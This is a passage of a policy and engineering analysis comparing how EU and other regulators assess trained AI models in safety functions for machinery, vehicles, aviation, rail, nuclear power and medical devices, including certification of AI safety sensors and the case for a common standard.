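The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and requires third-party assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed these requirements and changed how they apply to machinery.

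| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses that the AI Act lists directly, including safety components in road traffic management and in gas, water and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and the deadline for equivalent rules in the Machinery Regulation |

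The amended Act defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI used only for convenience, performance optimization or similar purposes, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The depth network clearly meets the definition. The program that plans delivery routes is harder to classify because it can make the robot more dangerous without malfunctioning, by choosing busier aisles. It could therefore fall outside the definition even though it would be Level C under TR 5469.

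Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the Act, including quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. EUROGIP notes that a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two, but that the effect on safety will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

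In the meantime, machine builders may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management. A robot maker therefore has a harmonised standard for showing that its organization is well run, but none for showing that its network rarely fails to detect people.

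Ståhl and Romani, European trade union officials, object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They are right, but moving machinery to its own law did not cause the delay, because medical devices remain directly under the AI Act and their manufacturers also have until August 2028.

A more serious gap could remain after that date. The new machinery requirements will cover only high-risk systems, and a system counts as high-risk only if it is part of a product that requires third-party assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the robot's built-in network needs no such assessment, so the new requirements would not cover it either. The Commission could prevent this by clarifying what "self-evolving" means.

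### Road vehicles

Car makers use several standards together. ISO 26262 covers hardware failures and conventional software faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI itself. These standards allow a trained model to contribute to a safety function without having to meet the vehicle's safety target alone.

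Hawkins's stop-sign example shows how far a single model can fall short of that target. The detector must find the sign in 95% of images and report a nonexistent sign in no more than about 1%. At ten images a second, that would allow about 360 false detections an hour. This rate is acceptable only because a separate component combines many images and may also use other information, such as the car's position on a map.

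ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI fails to meet a requirement or meets it for only some inputs. That team can then compensate, for example by disabling self-driving in dense fog. This is more realistic for trained models than expecting developers to fix every failed test.

The example also shows why someone independent should check the evidence. The car is meant for British roads, but the images Hawkins describes were taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers check that the two cameras are comparable and remove signs that Britain does not use. They also merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs to balance the data. However, the requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, and Hawkins does not mention adding British signs that Germany lacks.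 This may not matter for stop signs, but the data do not meet the requirement as written.

The developers also start from a network that had been used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins considers the two driving tasks similar enough to reuse the network, and this saves a lot of training. But the network then has behaviour learned from data the developers did not choose, and they have to test for that as well.

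Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers use shortcomings found after deployment to improve the data set, so a fleet can supply data for the next version without the vehicles' model parameters changing on the road. Such standards are voluntary in themselves. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can require a recall. US states can also restrict driverless operation.

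### Aviation, rail and nuclear power

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in 2024. The guidance covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) or works with a person as part of a team (Level 2), but not more autonomous systems (Level 3). It requires developers to freeze a model before approval, so the model cannot learn in flight.

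EASA replaces the usual software evidence with what it calls learning assurance. Developers have to justify the data, control and verify the training, and check that the model still behaves as intended on the aircraft's own computer. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint group to turn such a process into a standard, ARP6983/ED-324. This kind of process can make the evidence more orderly, but it cannot by itself show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours.

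The European Union has left aviation more freedom than machinery. The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, whereas for machinery it must ensure that they are "reflected", with a consistent level of protection. The Omnibus also preserves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures.

Rail engineers have less specific guidance. Their software standard, EN 50716, treats AI as a technique whose use must be justified, which leaves most of the argument about a particular model to the developer and the assessor. Railways expect software changes to be controlled, and a model that altered itself in service would be hard to reconcile with that. In the EU, a national safety authority or the European Union Agency for Railways authorizes new trains.

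Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI but have not given general permission to use it. In 2024, the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which bases the level of scrutiny on the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy. A model that sorts maintenance reports and one that shuts down a reactor would therefore need very different evidence, and the national regulator decides whether that evidence is sufficient. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines designed for nuclear installations if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety.

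### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for models that change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan may include changes that the software makes automatically, so a model can learn in service within approved limits.

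For the robot, such a plan might allow retraining for new warehouse lamps if the new version passes a specified test, but not retraining for outdoor use. The plan would depend almost entirely on that test, because nobody can predict everything that retraining will change.

Testing works better for many medical devices because their permitted error rates are much higher. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. In a study of 900 patients, it missed about 13% of those with more than mild disease. A few hundred patients are enough to measure an error rate of that size. By contrast, the robot's team would need 30 million encounters without a miss to support its target, and another 30 million after each retraining.

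The Machinery Regulation also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. An update counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it affects safety in specified ways. But the Regulation has no procedure like the FDA's, in which a regulator reviews the plan.

European medical device makers may have a reason to avoid updating their AI systems. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can keep selling that system without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. If authorities treat retraining as a significant change, a manufacturer could save money by not retraining a model, even after drift has made it less accurate.

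The table compares the sectors. The entries for machinery and rail describe European rules, and those for medical devices describe American ones.

| Sector | May a trained model carry a safety function? | May it learn in service? | What replaces the usual evidence? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Yes | Only if the changes cannot create a hazard | No agreed method yet | The manufacturer, with a notified body for "self-evolving" systems |
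| Road vehicles | Yes, as part of a safe vehicle | Normally through new versions | Data requirements, tests and an assurance argument | An approval authority in the EU, the manufacturer in the US |
| Aviation | Case by case | Not under EASA's 2024 guidance | Learning assurance | The aviation authority |
| Rail | Only with a case-by-case justification | Hard to reconcile with software change control | No agreed method yet | The railway authority |
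| Nuclear power | Case by case | Case by case | A safety case that matches the consequences and autonomy | The national nuclear regulator |
| Medical devices | Yes | Yes, within an authorized plan | Measured clinical performance | The FDA |

### What certified AI sensors have proved

At least one AI-based safety device, the NeuraSafe camera sensor, is already certified to the functional safety standard EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. Invanta, a Czech company, announced the SIL 1 sensor in April 2025. When it detects someone, the sensor can stop a machine, keep it from starting, or warn the operator. Brno Region describes the company's device as a small box containing a camera and a computing unit with a neural network.

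The announcement gives the function and the level, but it does not name the certifier or specify whether the assessment covered the trained model. A certificate can confirm that the camera, processor and output circuits rarely break, or that the developers wrote the surrounding software with the required techniques, without showing how often a working sensor fails to detect a person.

The SIL 1 claim would be strong if it included the network's misses. SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. With ten people entering the zone each hour, the sensor would have to miss fewer than one in a million, even if nothing else in it failed. Three million independent entries without a miss would support that figure. The certifier may well have relied on careful development instead, as assessors do for ordinary software, but a buyer cannot tell from the announcement whether it did.

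exida's certificate for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor, which mentions no trained model, is more informative. It limits the safety function to objects larger than the device's stated detection capability, so a buyer knows what the sensor should detect. It also names the performance level, PL d, a grade used for machinery that corresponds roughly to SIL 2. Separately, it gives the systematic capability and the date of the next audit. An equivalent certificate for an AI camera would have to state which people it detects, in what light, at what distance and in which postures, and also which version of the network the assessor examined.

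A German scheme, GS-BAU-70, is closer to testing the network itself. It covers safety-related assistance systems on machines and commercial vehicles. The maker of the LUIS EDGE AI camera, which uses deep-learning models to detect objects, states that the camera is certified to this scheme. A newer set of test principles from Germany's statutory accident insurers, DGUV (2026), applies to cameras that distinguish people from objects by their shape. Since February 2026, assessors can use these principles to check the zone in which such a camera detects a person.

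These tests measure what the trained model does, which a hardware failure rate cannot capture. But the maker of the LUIS camera gives no SIL, and the driver still has to act on the camera's warnings. Standard test figures also represent real people imperfectly, so a network might reliably recognize an upright dummy and still miss a worker bending over a pallet.

Under the Machinery Regulation, type-examination certificates issued under the old directive before January 2027 stay valid until they expire. An AI sensor that already has one can therefore stay on the market without an immediate decision on whether its network is self-evolving.

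### Why the sectors differ

What regulators and assessors accept depends partly on whether the system has a safe state. The warehouse robot can stop within about a second, so its designers can accept many false alarms. An aircraft has to keep flying. A medical program may have no safe answer, because a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment can both harm the patient.

However, having a safe state does not automatically make a sector more open to AI. A nuclear reactor can shut down, although it still needs cooling afterwards. Its protection system can decide when to shut it down using physical quantities such as temperature and pressure, which conventional instruments measure well. There is therefore much less reason to use a trained model there than in a car, which has to recognize pedestrians.

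Exposure affects how good the evidence has to be. The robot meets people ten times an hour, and each miss might injure one person, whereas a single aircraft or reactor accident could harm hundreds or more. Regulators in those sectors want failure probabilities too low to demonstrate directly by testing. A driver-assistance camera can be allowed more mistakes if the driver is attentive, because the driver prevents some of the accidents.

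Sectors also collect operating data at very different speeds. A million cars that each pass ten stop signs a day would together pass 30 million in three days, although many of those passes would not be independent. If 400 reactors each needed one emergency shutdown a year, it would take 75 years to collect 30,000 successful shutdowns, enough to bound the failure probability at one in 10,000. That result would apply to each reactor only if the reactors were alike.

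Legal tradition explains much of the remaining difference between sectors. European machinery law sets general goals and lets most manufacturers show for themselves that they have met them, usually with the help of standards. This works badly when there are no standards. Aviation and nuclear regulators can ask for more evidence before they approve a design, so they can work without a finished AI standard, although developers face more uncertainty. The FDA can authorize a specific device and its future changes in one decision because it already reviews medical evidence before a device is sold.

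### The case for and against a common standard

Trained models have many of the same problems in every sector. A network that detects people could work on a forklift, a lorry or a tram, and a gap in its training data would affect all three. If every sector wrote its own rules, its manufacturer would have to repeat much of the work, and assessors might disagree about what a term such as "self-evolving" means. A common standard could also spare smaller sectors from developing their own methods.

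The German camera schemes show that sectors can share some test methods. GS-BAU-70 covers both machines and commercial vehicles, and DGUV refers to an automotive standard for pedestrian test targets. A common test could measure a detector's miss rate under stated conditions, and each sector could then decide whether that rate was low enough.

Common rules could also make assessors' competence easier to compare. Under the amended AI Act, notified bodies must specify which kinds of AI they are qualified to assess, such as systems that process images or agentic AI. But the European Union's list of product codes no longer includes machinery, so a body that assesses a warehouse robot does not have to show its AI expertise in this way, even if the robot's network closely resembles one in a medical device.

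The main argument against a single standard is that the same error rate can have very different consequences. Suppose a camera misses one person in 1,000, and an attentive driver independently misses one in 1,000. Together they miss one in a million, but without the driver, the camera misses a thousand times as many. A standard that set one limit for both uses would be too strict with a driver or too lenient without one. If it set no limit, developers would still have to find one elsewhere, as they do with TR 5469.

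A broad standard can also take longer to write, because more groups have to agree. The delays to the AI Act's standards support this, though they do not prove that separate standards would have arrived sooner. The first to appear was on quality management, probably in part because it does not require agreement on how often a network may fail to detect a person.

The European Union has been inconsistent about whether the AI Act duplicates product laws. One recital of the Digital Omnibus describes the Act as adding to those laws "without duplicating them", while another justifies moving machinery under its own rules by citing the risk of overlaps. The compromise keeps similar goals across sectors but allows them to be written into the separate rules for machinery and aviation.

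Dividing requirements into a shared part and a sector-specific part is sensible if the shared part includes more than goals. Sectors could use the same definitions, data records, test methods and descriptions of what a certificate covers, perhaps through TS 22440. Each sector should set its own failure limits, safe responses and rules for learning while in use, because these depend on the machine and the people near it. A warehouse robot's manufacturer could then reuse a camera test from the car industry, but would still have to show that the robot stops often enough in a warehouse.
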